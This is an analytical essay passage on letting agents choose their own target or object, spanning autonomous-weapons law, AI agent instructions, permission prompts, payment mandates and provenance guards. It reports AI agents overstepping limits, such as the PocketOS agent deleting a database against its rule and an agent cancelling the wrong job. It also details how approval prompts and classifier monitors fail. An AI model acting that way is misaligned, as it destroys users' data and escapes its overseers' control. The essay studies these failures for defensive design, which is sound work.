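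This is a good objection to the idea that all checking ends at activation. The ICRC could answer that the user must be satisfied at activation and that the weapon's later checks are an additional safeguard, but it would then have to accept that the law requires these checks too.

A user who selects a target in advance has individuated the intended target, but the weapon may strike a different one, and this is a weak point in Sari's dividing line. According to Sari's post, such a user can complete all four parts before launching the weapon. That is true of a shell fired at a bridge, but less true of a Harpoon, which has to find its ship again on arrival. The Navy crew that fired at the hulk off Hawaii knew exactly which ship it meant to hit, but the missile hit the Jag Vivek. The duty didn't apply because that was a peacetime exercise, but the same could happen in a war.

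### Would the ICRC's view forbid every autonomous weapon?

Sari claims that the ICRC's position, followed to its end, leaves no lawful use for any autonomous weapon. The argument has three premises:

1. A human must make every legal determination before activation.
2. Individuating the target is, at least in part, a legal determination.
3. When a weapon selects its own target, individuation can happen only after activation.

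If all three are true, nobody can ever use such a weapon lawfully. A few commentators accept this, but the ICRC doesn't, since it wants to prohibit only some autonomous weapons and restrict the others.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Sari supports it by pointing out that the parts of verification mix questions of fact and law, so people can't leave the facts to the machine and decide only the law themselves. That is convincing for a building that may have become a military objective through its use, but less so for a radar. Once a person has decided that every radar of a certain type in a certain area is a lawful target, whether a particular emitter is one of them looks like a question of fact.

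The ICRC can also say that a judgment about every possible target covers each of them, even if the user can't name any. For example, a warship's gun might fire only at objects approaching at more than twice the speed of sound. No airliner in service flies that fast, so a captain far out at sea can be satisfied that anything the gun could hit is a weapon or a military aircraft, without knowing what will come or when. The captain has made the legal judgment beforehand, and the gun only has to measure speed and direction.

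The ICRC's view rules out only those autonomous weapons whose users can't be sure that everything the weapon might strike is a lawful target. That still rules out a lot. It would allow a Harpy over a stretch of sea where only enemy warships carry radars of the listed types, but not over a border region where a neutral neighbor owns the same model. Wood's commander was trying to meet the ICRC's condition when she sent her tank-hunting weapon out at night, while farmers were indoors.

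In practice the two views often agree. In the earlier example of 2 targets among 200 other objects, more than half of the weapon's matches were wrong. With that error rate, the user could not be satisfied about every strike, as the ICRC requires, and a match could hardly count as verification for Sari either. The views differ on a weapon with a very good recognizer that searches for hours in an area its user can't predict. For Sari, the weapon's own check may satisfy the duty, but the ICRC requires the user to be satisfied about every strike before launch, and she probably couldn't be over so many hours.

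### What the weapon can do once it has found a target

If some duties remain open after activation, Sari sees three ways to meet them.

The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, along with its sensor data. Sari calls this operationally self-defeating because it slows the attack. That is right for a gun that has only seconds to defend a ship against missiles, but less obviously right for a weapon that has a working radio link and has been circling above slow-moving trucks for two hours. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible, and a short delay to let someone look at a picture may well be feasible in the second case, unless the enemy is jamming the link.

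Alternatively, the weapon could make the assessment itself. Sari reports wide agreement that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

The last option is to program the weapon to break off whenever an attack would require a judgment it can't make. This is technically the easiest, but it makes the weapon much less useful. It would have to break off when civilians are near, and even when the strike might damage a civilian shed, because that too calls for a judgment about proportionality. The weapon must also be able to recognize such cases, and one whose sensor detects only radar signals can't detect a shed.

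People remain responsible for following the law of targeting whichever method an army chooses, because the law of armed conflict places no obligations on machines. Sari's test for delegating a task to a weapon is whether the operator can anticipate how the weapon will perform the task and account afterwards for how it was performed.

### Two definitions that depend on who fixes the target

These questions arise only if the weapon chooses the target, so governments need to define when it does. Under the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets after activation without further input from an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. These definitions date from January 2023, and Sari was still citing them in August 2026. Tan (2026), in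 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that they need an update. The directive also restricts use. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, reads one paragraph as barring the department from fielding autonomous weapons without limits on time and area, which is close to what the ICRC wants as law.

The United Nations text comes from a group of government experts that works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group had spent much of its time debating these verbs, dropping "identify" in May 2025 and restoring it in December. Sari thought this debate was misplaced because people and machines each do part of the identifying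 and selecting, and what matters is which parts people complete before activation.

Another passage in the draft dealt with that. It provided that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if they have determined the specific target or group of targets. In the terms used here, the first case is late binding and the second is early binding.

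Neither definition covers software that only recommends targets. Israel's Habsora, for example, reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data to suggest targets to analysts, and a person decides whether to attack. Sari notes that such software can reduce the person's role to confirming the software's choice. Users who routinely approve a coding agent's requests have much the same role.

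### One convoy, or any enemy vehicle

From August 31, 2026, the first day of their final session, the experts argued over the second sentence. The transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) are unofficial and come from speech-recognition software, so they are more reliable for the delegates' arguments than for their exact words.

According to the United Nations transcript for September 1, the Norwegian delegate said Norway understood the exclusion to cover an attack on one enemy vehicle with a known license plate. In Norway's view, it also covered a group with a common identity in space and time, such as one convoy of tanks on one road, even if nobody had singled out each tank. It didn't cover enemy vehicles in general. Norway thought it also didn't cover three known enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, because they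 don't form a group.

Several delegations wanted to replace "specific group of targets" with "group of specific targets". The two phrases differ in the way that Quine's two readings of "I want a sloop" do. With the first, people must have determined a group G:

∃G (people have determined G ∧ the weapon may attack anything in G)

With the second, they must have determined each target:

∀x (the weapon may attack x → people have determined x)

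If an ambulance is traveling in the convoy, the difference between the two phrases could decide whether anyone has to notice it before the launch. Bangladesh preferred the second phrase, arguing that the first might let a weapon pick out individual targets within a broader category. Panama, Colombia and the ICRC also supported the second. South Korea was prepared to keep the first if everyone agreed on what it meant.

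The other dispute was about time. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had determined the circumstances of the attack as well as the target. This condition would narrow the exclusion, so more weapons would count as autonomous. Brazil's delegate feared that states would otherwise use the exclusion for weapons whose operators had named a target but did not know the conditions in which the weapon would attack it. Ireland called this a loophole, because the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels.

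Israel objected for that reason. Its delegate said that the question is who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon carries out that decision. Once people have chosen the target, they have made the critical judgment. This is a sound way to tell early from late binding, and Sari would draw the boundary in the same place. But Brazil and Ireland were worried about whether the choice would still be valid when the weapon arrived. A target chosen at noon may have a school bus beside it at three, and a missile may find a different ship near the expected position.

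China's delegate pointed out that armed forces have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that the person who sets one can't determine when it will go off. If the exclusion required people to fix the moment, the definition would cover many weapons that nobody considers autonomous. An ordinary mine is a weak example, because the person who lays it hasn't determined a specific target either, so the exclusion wouldn't apply with or without the condition about time. The objection holds for a mine meant for one particular ship that will leave harbor on an unknown day.

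The delegates offered several compromises. Britain proposed referring to the "circumstances" of the engagement instead of its moment, and the United States suggested the "timing" of the attack. Singapore's delegate said no one can determine circumstances such as the weather or what an enemy will do, and proposed requiring people only to take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil replied that this would defeat the purpose of the condition.

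The dispute between Sari and the ICRC came up in the same session. The chair had proposed letting people exercise control indirectly, for instance through limits set in advance, provided they had determined that the weapon's use would comply with the law. The American delegate answered that existing law requires good-faith judgments based on the available information, but no specific finding of compliance, and that such a finding isn't always possible in practice. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected that the chair had also removed a reference to limiting the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. Judging by the earlier figures for ten and fifty strikes, that number matters a great deal to anyone who has to vouch for every attack.

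### The wording of September 4

The group adopted its report on September 4. Sari quotes the agreed definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

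Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained on the record how the group understood the exclusion, according to the United Nations transcript of the meeting. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the weapon only a category, and the weapon determines which objects in it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. With this explanation, the chair answered Bangladesh's concern about broad categories but didn't address Brazil's about circumstances.

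The table applies the American directive and the chair's statement to Norway's examples.

| What people determine before launch | US directive | UN text |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle with a known license plate | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| One convoy on one road | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Three known fighters in different places | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous on Norway's reading, though the chair's statement may allow the opposite |
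| Any enemy vehicle in the area | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The same words can belong in different rows. "The armored vehicles in grid square D-14" refers to a specific group if the commander has watched those vehicles on a drone's camera and means them, but to a category if she means whatever armored vehicles are there. Donnellan drew this distinction between two uses of a description.

The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is intended to do. The chair said the UN definition depends on what a weapon can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose. Yet the UN definition's exclusion depends on what people have decided about a particular attack. A Harpoon missile fired at a chosen ship would be outside the definition, while the same missile fired toward a group of ships, set to hit any of them, might be inside it.

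Sari sees another problem with the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated", as a missile and its launcher are. The new phrase could cover a loose network in which one sensor detects a target, another confirms it and a third machine fires, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which machines make up the weapon. A sensor that might contribute to an attack could need the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

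### No treaty yet

The experts' text is not a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. A day earlier, the French delegate had reminded the others that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript for September 3. The convention's review conference in Geneva in November was to decide what to do with the text.

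By the middle of that conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That wasn't enough because the conference works by consensus, and the delegates couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

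日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the conference decided on November 20 that the expert group would keep drafting rules until 2028. The conference left the group to recommend whether those rules should be legally binding. Meanwhile, Article 57 applies to these weapons as it does to any others, and each state has to decide for itself how much of the verification it can leave to the weapon.

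## How to write an instruction whose object will be chosen later

A principal who lets an agent choose the object can still decide a lot in advance. Ji and colleagues regard the action, the object and the environment as the minimum an agent needs to know to act safely. If the object is still open, the principal also has to specify in the instruction how to choose it and what to do if the choice is difficult.

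Take "clean up the old backups". The table lists what such an instruction must settle and gives one way to settle it.

| Part of the instruction | What the short version leaves open | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether to delete, compress or move them | Delete |
| Description | Which system's backups, and how old | The staging database's daily backups that were more than 90 days old at nine this morning |
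| Place, account and environment | Anything the agent's login can reach | Look only in the folder "staging-daily", using the staging account |
| Number | One or thousands | Delete at most 40 |
| Standard of match | Whether a file name is enough | Go by the backup service's record of source and date, not by the file name |
| Ties, conflicts and no match | Everything | If more than 40 fit, delete none and send me the list. If the records conflict, keep the backup. If nothing fits, tell me |
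| When to ask | Everything | Ask before deleting a backup that anyone has opened in the past month, or if fewer than 80 would remain |
| Expiry | No end | Stop at six this evening |

The numbers help catch mistakes. If the engineer last did this a month ago, about 30 daily backups should now be too old. An agent that finds 400 is probably looking in the wrong place, or she has misremembered. If the instruction were "delete the first 40", there would be no such check, and the agent would delete 40 of the wrong files. About 90 backups should also remain. If there are far fewer, the nightly backup has been failing, and the old copies may be the only good ones.

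Because the description fixes a time, nothing the agent does can change which backups fit it. The expiry covers the case where the agent crashes and somebody restarts it next week, since by then a colleague may have started to rely on one of the old backups.

Writing all this takes longer than opening the folder and picking the files by hand, but it is worth the effort if the instruction will run every month or if nobody could undo its mistakes.

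### Limits set by access

The rewritten instruction still works only if the agent follows it. The agent at PocketOS had a rule against destructive commands and deleted the database anyway. A limit is more reliable if the server enforces it, for instance through a login that can delete files only in "staging-daily" and stops working at six. Such limits work well for place, account, environment and expiry, but they can't determine which backup in the folder the engineer meant.

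A program with correct access settings can still do damage when it acts on a name supplied from elsewhere. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could give its compiler the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that folder, the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

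The customer had no right to write to that file, and the compiler had the right only so that it could record its statistics. The compiler was acting for both the customer and the operators, but it couldn't tell the system whose authority it was using to open a particular file. Hardy considers having the compiler check file names but finds no good rule, because some customers might have legitimate access to files in SYSX, and the list of sensitive files would keep changing. The operators tried letting the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

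Hardy's solution is the capability, which identifies an object and carries the right to act on it. A customer who wants output in a certain file hands over a capability for that file instead of its name. She can't hand over a capability for the billing file because she doesn't have one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that such systems are fundamentally different from ordinary access control.

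An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy. Suppose it works with the engineer's login and reads a customer's support ticket saying that the broken file is "orders.db" and should be deleted. If the agent deletes that file, it is using the engineer's authority on a target the customer named, and the server checks only that the login is valid. Similarly, at PocketOS, the token gave the right to delete any volume in the account, but the volume's ID came from elsewhere.

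Late binding makes capabilities harder to use, because the engineer can't hand over a capability for an object that nobody has chosen yet. She can instead hand over one for a folder that contains only permitted objects. Or an ordinary program can search for backups that meet the fixed limits and return a single-use permission to delete each one. The agent then chooses among those backups, and can't delete a different one just because a support ticket names it. It may still choose the wrong backup from the list. If the program selects backups by their labels, the agent must not be able to change the labels, or it could add backups to its own list.

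### Choosing first and acting after approval

Many principals prefer to split the task in two. The agent first searches and returns the identifier of the object it has chosen, then acts only after a person or a rule has approved that identifier. This in effect turns late binding back into early binding, because the approval fixes the object before the agent acts.

Like any question to the engineer, the request for approval has to include details about the object that weren't in her instruction. It helps to name the next-best candidate too. The approval should apply only to that object in its current state, so that the agent has to ask again if the object or its state changes.

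The main weakness of permission prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users approve 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a newer figure of 97% in August 2026. Neither figure alone shows that people are careless, because most prompts probably concern safe commands that deserve approval.

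An experiment in the August post provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts.

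If an agent chooses the wrong object with probability e and the reviewer notices with probability d, the chance that a wrong choice gets through is

e(1 − d)

If the error rate e is 5%, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors reduces the chance of an uncaught error to 0.5%, while one who catches 13.6% reduces it only to 4.3%. Reviewers may do even worse with wrong objects than with dangerous commands, since a command that deletes the wrong volume looks just like one that deletes the right one.

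People seem to look harder at plans than at individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of the permission requests. They may reject plans for other reasons, such as disliking the design, so this doesn't prove that they notice more errors. But it is a reason to show the engineer one list of 30 backups instead of 30 separate prompts.

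The approval can also come from a program. Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a second model check each risky action. This check blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude overstepping, the checker let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

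In a late-binding error described by Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the list of running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user may have meant another job, and the one the agent found may belong to somebody else. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the search results, which could contain an attacker's instructions. It can be used to establish that the user never named this job, but not whether the agent found the job's ID in the list or made it up. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

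A fixed rule is better for checking the conditions the engineer wrote down. A short script can confirm, with the same reliability every time, that each backup on the agent's list is in the right folder, is old enough and comes from the staging database. But it can't detect that she forgot to mention the auditors, who need one of the backups.

### Signed limits and signed baskets

The payments industry is building a version of this pattern for shopping agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what somebody authorized. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the record.

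*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two main mandates in the original version of AP2. An Intent Mandate recorded the user's general instruction, and a Cart Mandate recorded approval of a specific purchase. For a task the user had authorized in advance, the agent could produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase precisely met the conditions of the Intent Mandate. But those conditions could be very loose. A sample Intent Mandate from AP2 has the description "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", a requirement that the shoes be refundable and an expiry time. The fields for shops and product codes are empty, and no shop could verify that a pair of shoes precisely met the condition "cool".

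The current version, 0.2, came out when Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in. According to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, this version adds payments made when the user isn't present. The protocol now has two mandates. The one for the purchase goes to the shop, and the one for the payment goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be open, with limits, or closed, applying to one final basket.

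If the user is present, she sees the final basket and signs the closed mandates. Otherwise, she signs open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis, describes the same division of signatures. The shop signs the basket in both cases.

| Signature | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's, on the basket | The shop offers these items at this price | Whether anybody wants them |
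| The user's, on the final basket | She approved this purchase | Whether she read it carefully |
| The user's, on the limits | She authorized this agent to buy within them | Which item the agent will buy |
| The agent's, on the final basket | The agent she authorized chose this basket | Whether it is what she had in mind |

The user may sign with her own key, or the company that provides the agent can sign for her after obtaining her consent on a screen that no language model controls. In the second case, a shop has to trust that company.

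AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example of an open mandate for one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. Each acceptable item has a product code. A basket with the red shoes and the socks passes, but one with both pairs of shoes, or with shoes and no socks, fails. The payment mandate can add a maximum price, a budget for repeated purchases, a list of permitted shops and a range of dates.

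AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the shop to check the basket against the limits and the companies handling the payment to check the payment, both using ordinary code rather than a language model. A limit that the checker doesn't recognize counts as failed. If the shop can't confirm that the basket meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final basket herself. So the shop and the agent both help decide when to ask the user.

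AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from manipulating a language model. The limits are supposed to cap the damage from a bad choice, but they don't ensure a good one. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says a dispute raises the questions of what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the purchase stayed within those bounds. The mandates help answer all of these. But the result can still be an unwanted fit, because the agent can stay within the bounds and buy the blue shoes for someone who was hoping for the red ones.

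Product codes also move part of the choice to an earlier stage. The agent has to turn "cool red shoes" into a list of codes before the user signs, and she can look at the list. If it contains a single code, only the time of purchase and perhaps the shop remain open. Some requests are hard to express as product codes. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets as soon as they become available, close to the main stage and for no more than $1,000. The standard limits cover the number and the price, but not "close to the main stage". Someone would have to list the acceptable seats by code, or define a new kind of limit and a procedure for checking it.

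The limit on number is weaker than it looks because it relies on the agent, which the protocol otherwise distrusts, to obey it. The agent must not use the same open mandate for a second basket until it has received a rejection of the first. The payment companies may refuse a duplicate but don't have to. AP2 suggests putting the agent's key under the control of ordinary code that checks each basket before signing.

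The protocol also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The mandates in its examples last one hour. That is enough for a ticket sale, but someone waiting for the price of a pair of shoes to drop may need one that lasts weeks.

In October 2026, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* reported that EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, had proposed a way for the companies involved in a payment to register and look up what the consumer authorized. PYMNTS also found that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments, so many may prefer to sign the final basket themselves.

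### Limits on weapons

The limits that governments and the ICRC have discussed for autonomous weapons correspond to parts of the backup instruction. A limit on target type restricts the description, a limit on area restricts the place, and a limit on duration sets an expiry. A limit on scale restricts the number of strikes.

Limiting the area and the duration, as explained earlier, leaves the weapon fewer other objects to mistake for a target, and the two effects multiply. Suppose r civilian vehicles enter each square kilometer every hour, the search covers A square kilometers for t hours, and the weapon mistakes each vehicle for a target with probability q. Then

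expected wrong matches = r × A × t × q

With r at 2 and q at 0.01, a six-hour search of 20 square kilometers gives 2.4 wrong matches. A half-hour search of 5 square kilometers with the same weapon and recognizer gives 0.05. The smaller search has no drawback if the commander has good reason to believe that the target is inside the smaller area. Otherwise, it may find no target.

A limit on scale, by contrast, caps the harm without making any single strike more accurate. A weapon with one warhead can hit only one wrong vehicle, but the limit doesn't protect the people in that vehicle.

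Some of these limits already exist in law. Article 36 notes that states have accepted limits on the number and active time of submunitions that use sensors to find targets. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions exempts a weapon of this kind only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to find a single target and to destroy or deactivate itself electronically, among other conditions.

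Article 36 also proposes prohibiting weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force, and weapons whose conditions people can't effectively understand. The software equivalents are an agent that can rewrite its own limits and one whose limits nobody can explain.

Weapons differ from payments in who can check the choice, because a shop sees the basket and can refuse it, but nobody is in a position to refuse a weapon's target. The limits on a weapon have to come from its design, such as its fuel, a timer or a boundary in its navigation software, and from its users' knowledge of the area. The proposals also cover ties in less detail. A commander who limits a weapon to one strike against one type of target still has to decide what it does if it finds two such targets.

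### Is early binding always safer?

A principal who chooses the object herself can inspect it before anything happens, and the agent can't pick another. Even so, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a good reason to doubt that this is always safer than leaving the choice to the agent with these precautions in place.

On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the coordinates that people had chosen. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-trading agency a few hundred meters away. The CIA had the agency's street address, but its officers located the building by extrapolating from addresses on nearby streets, a method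 too imprecise for choosing a bombing target, and settled on the embassy. The Chinese government rejected the explanation that the bombing was a mistake.

According to Tenet, the description of the target was sound, but people bound it to the wrong building before the aircraft took off. Early binding then guaranteed that the bombs would hit that building, because they had no way to check it against what the planners wanted. Late binding might not have done better. A bomb with a camera would have detected a large office building roughly where one was supposed to be, and might well have attacked it.

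Early binding, in which the principal chooses the object when she writes the instruction, is safer if she can identify the object reliably and it won't move or change before the agent acts. It is worse if her information is poor or out of date and the agent will have better information when it acts. For example, an engineer who copies a volume ID from last year's diagram into an instruction may name the wrong volume.

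A principal can also combine the two by choosing the object beforehand and having the agent act only if its own search leads to the same one. Suppose her choice is wrong 5% of the time, the agent's is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of cases, so the agent acts on a wrong object at most 0.5% of the time. However, they disagree in about 14% of cases, and somebody has to resolve those.

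That calculation fails if both choices rely on the same bad information. The Belgrade target went through several reviews, but the reviewers' databases didn't have the location the embassy had moved to in 1996. Another review with the same databases would have approved the target again. One intelligence officer doubted the location and phoned colleagues about it before the strike, but his doubts didn't lead anyone to call it off.

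## How to record and test the agent's choice of object

When an agent picks the wrong object, investigators depend on what the agent and the systems around it recorded. By contrast, George Tenet could tell Congress how the CIA had located the wrong building in Belgrade because investigators could question the people who had done it.

An ordinary server log doesn't show how an agent chose the object it acted on. For a deleted volume, it typically shows the time, the login, the command, the volume's ID and whether the command succeeded. These entries would be the same whether the agent had compared forty volumes or taken the first one on the list. The log doesn't contain the instruction, which the server never received, or the volumes that the agent passed over. At PocketOS, the surviving request didn't show where the agent had found the volume ID.

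### A record of one deletion

Suppose the engineer's agent deletes a volume one afternoon in November 2026. This invented record would let an outsider reconstruct the choice:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction as given | "Delete the old staging volume", typed by the engineer at 14:02:10 |
| Search | Every volume the login can reach: 212 volumes, 3 of 3 pages read |
| Deciding rule | The tag is exactly "staging" and no machine is using the volume. The model wrote the rule and a script applied it |
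| Time of check | 14:03:40 |
| Time of act | 14:03:52 |
| State before | vol-0a31 unattached, 200 GB, backup copy made at 14:03:30 |
| State after | vol-0a31 gone, backup copy intact, other 211 volumes unchanged |

The record also lists the candidates and the evidence for each:

| Candidate | Tag | Created | In use | Last written | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vol-0a31 | staging | January 2025 | No | March 2026 | Deleted |
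| vol-0b77 | staging | August 2026 | Yes | Same day | Rejected: in use |
| vol-0c52 | stg-old | June 2024 | No | May 2025 | Rejected: wrong tag |

The server's log would show only that the agent's login deleted vol-0a31 at 14:03:52. The full record shows that the agent may have deleted the wrong volume. The volume tagged "stg-old" is older, has gone longer without being written to, and has a tag that sounds more like what the engineer asked for. The agent rejected it because the rule required an exact tag. Only the engineer can say which volume she meant, but she can now see the alternative and restore the deleted volume from the copy. The record also shows that 12 seconds passed between the check and the deletion, during which something could have changed.

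The harness should write as much of this record as possible, because it can copy the instruction, the search results and the times directly. The rule used to choose the object is harder to record. If a script applied the rule, an investigator can run the script again. If the model picked a volume itself, the harness can store only the reasoning that the model wrote down, which may not be what determined the choice. The record should state whether the script or the model made the choice.

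The record should also include the agent's search, because a volume the agent never listed can't appear among the ones it rejected. The harness should store the record where the agent's login can't change it, because an agent clearing out old files might otherwise delete it. The signed mandates used for purchases preserve the limits and the final basket, but not the products the agent passed over.

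### Tracing an action back to the instruction

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a way to check an agent's justification before the agent acts. Provenance is the origin and history of a piece of data. Database researchers use the idea to trace where a value came from, which records justify it and how a program computed it.

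Their program, ProvenanceGuard, intercepts every command that would change something and uses a language model to make three checks:

- **The tool.** It has to suit the step that the agent is trying to carry out. An agent asked to request $30 from Daniel has no justification for a tool that sends him money.
- **The values.** Each one must follow from the user's request or from the result of an earlier command. An exact match isn't necessary. A payment of $1,700 can follow from two months' rent at $850. The check exempts text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
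- **The interpretation.** No other action may be equally well supported. If a user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so it shouldn't do either without asking.

For the second check, let a be the set of parameters p in the command with their values v, and E the evidence in the request and the earlier results. The condition is

∀(p, v) ∈ a, ∃e ∈ E: v can be derived from e

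In the third check, the model doesn't see the agent's proposed action, because a model that sees the proposal may just rationalize it. If any check fails, the program blocks the command.

One evaluation compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt asking a model whether an agent's action was misaligned, meaning that it departed from the user's intent. The tests used 11 models and recorded runs from two benchmarks, Agent-SafetyBench for tasks with missing information and WorkBench for tasks with known correct actions.

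| Average over the 11 models | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

On Agent-SafetyBench, a single prompt that included the provenance questions missed 14.7%, so both the questions and the separate stages helped. A guard that blocked everything would miss nothing, so unnecessary interruptions matter as much as misses. She and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in these interruptions on Agent-SafetyBench, but with only 34 well-behaved runs from that benchmark, they could not rule out a modest increase.

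A value can be traced to its source and still be wrong. The ID vol-0a31 came from a real search, so it would pass the check on values even if the engineer meant vol-0c52. The check on interpretation might reveal that both volumes fit, but only if the search had returned both. A file name in a customer's support ticket also has a traceable origin, so a record should distinguish what the engineer wrote from what the agent read elsewhere.

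Another weakness of the check on tools is that it relies on the agent's own description of the current step, which may be wrong. If an agent has wrongly decided that it must delete a volume to fix a login problem, as happened at PocketOS, a deletion tool would pass the check because it fits that step.

### Testing with other descriptions and other candidates

Before deployment, a team can run the agent many times in a copy of its environment, changing one thing at a time, as Ji and colleagues did with the wording in UnderSpecBench. For example, the team could write ten descriptions that all fit the same storage volume, from its full ID to "the staging disk from before the move". In every run, the agent should either choose that volume or ask which one is meant. A script should restore the environment before each run and judge the result by what changed, so that the score doesn't rely on the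 agent's own report.

The team can then add near-identical candidates, such as a second volume tagged "staging" that a machine is using. If the instruction says to delete the unused staging volume, a careful agent can rule out the new one and finish the task. If both volumes fit the instruction, the agent passes only by asking which one to delete. The tests need both cases because otherwise an agent could do well by always guessing or always asking.

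The team should also swap which candidate is correct. An agent that always takes the first volume on the list will score 100% if the right volume always comes first. Exchanging the two volumes' tags, dates and contents, while leaving their places in the list alone, exposes this habit. The fairest score counts a pair of tests as passed only if the agent gets both versions right:

| How the agent chooses between two volumes | Single tests passed | Pairs passed |
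|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first | 50% | 0% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 25% |
| Reads the evidence correctly | 100% | 100% |

Weapon testers can make similar changes. If every test image of a tank comes from the same firing range, the system may have learned to recognize the range rather than the tank. Putting a bulldozer where the tank stood, and the tank in a farmyard, would help reveal this.

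### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the agent completes 300 independent trials without choosing a wrong object. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The agent may be much better than that, but the trials can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, it would choose about 100 wrong objects in 10,000 choices. With n clean trials, the bound is roughly 3/n:

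| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong objects in 10,000 choices at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A single error in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation requires independent trials, and tests of agents often aren't independent. A team might run 10 tasks 30 times each and count 300 trials. If the agent nearly always makes the same choice when it repeats a task, the team has learned little more than it would from 10 trials, for which the bound is 26%. The same problem arises when a team tests many wordings of one task. The bound also doesn't hold if the team fixes the agent's failures and then reruns the same tests, because the agent has in effect seen the answers.

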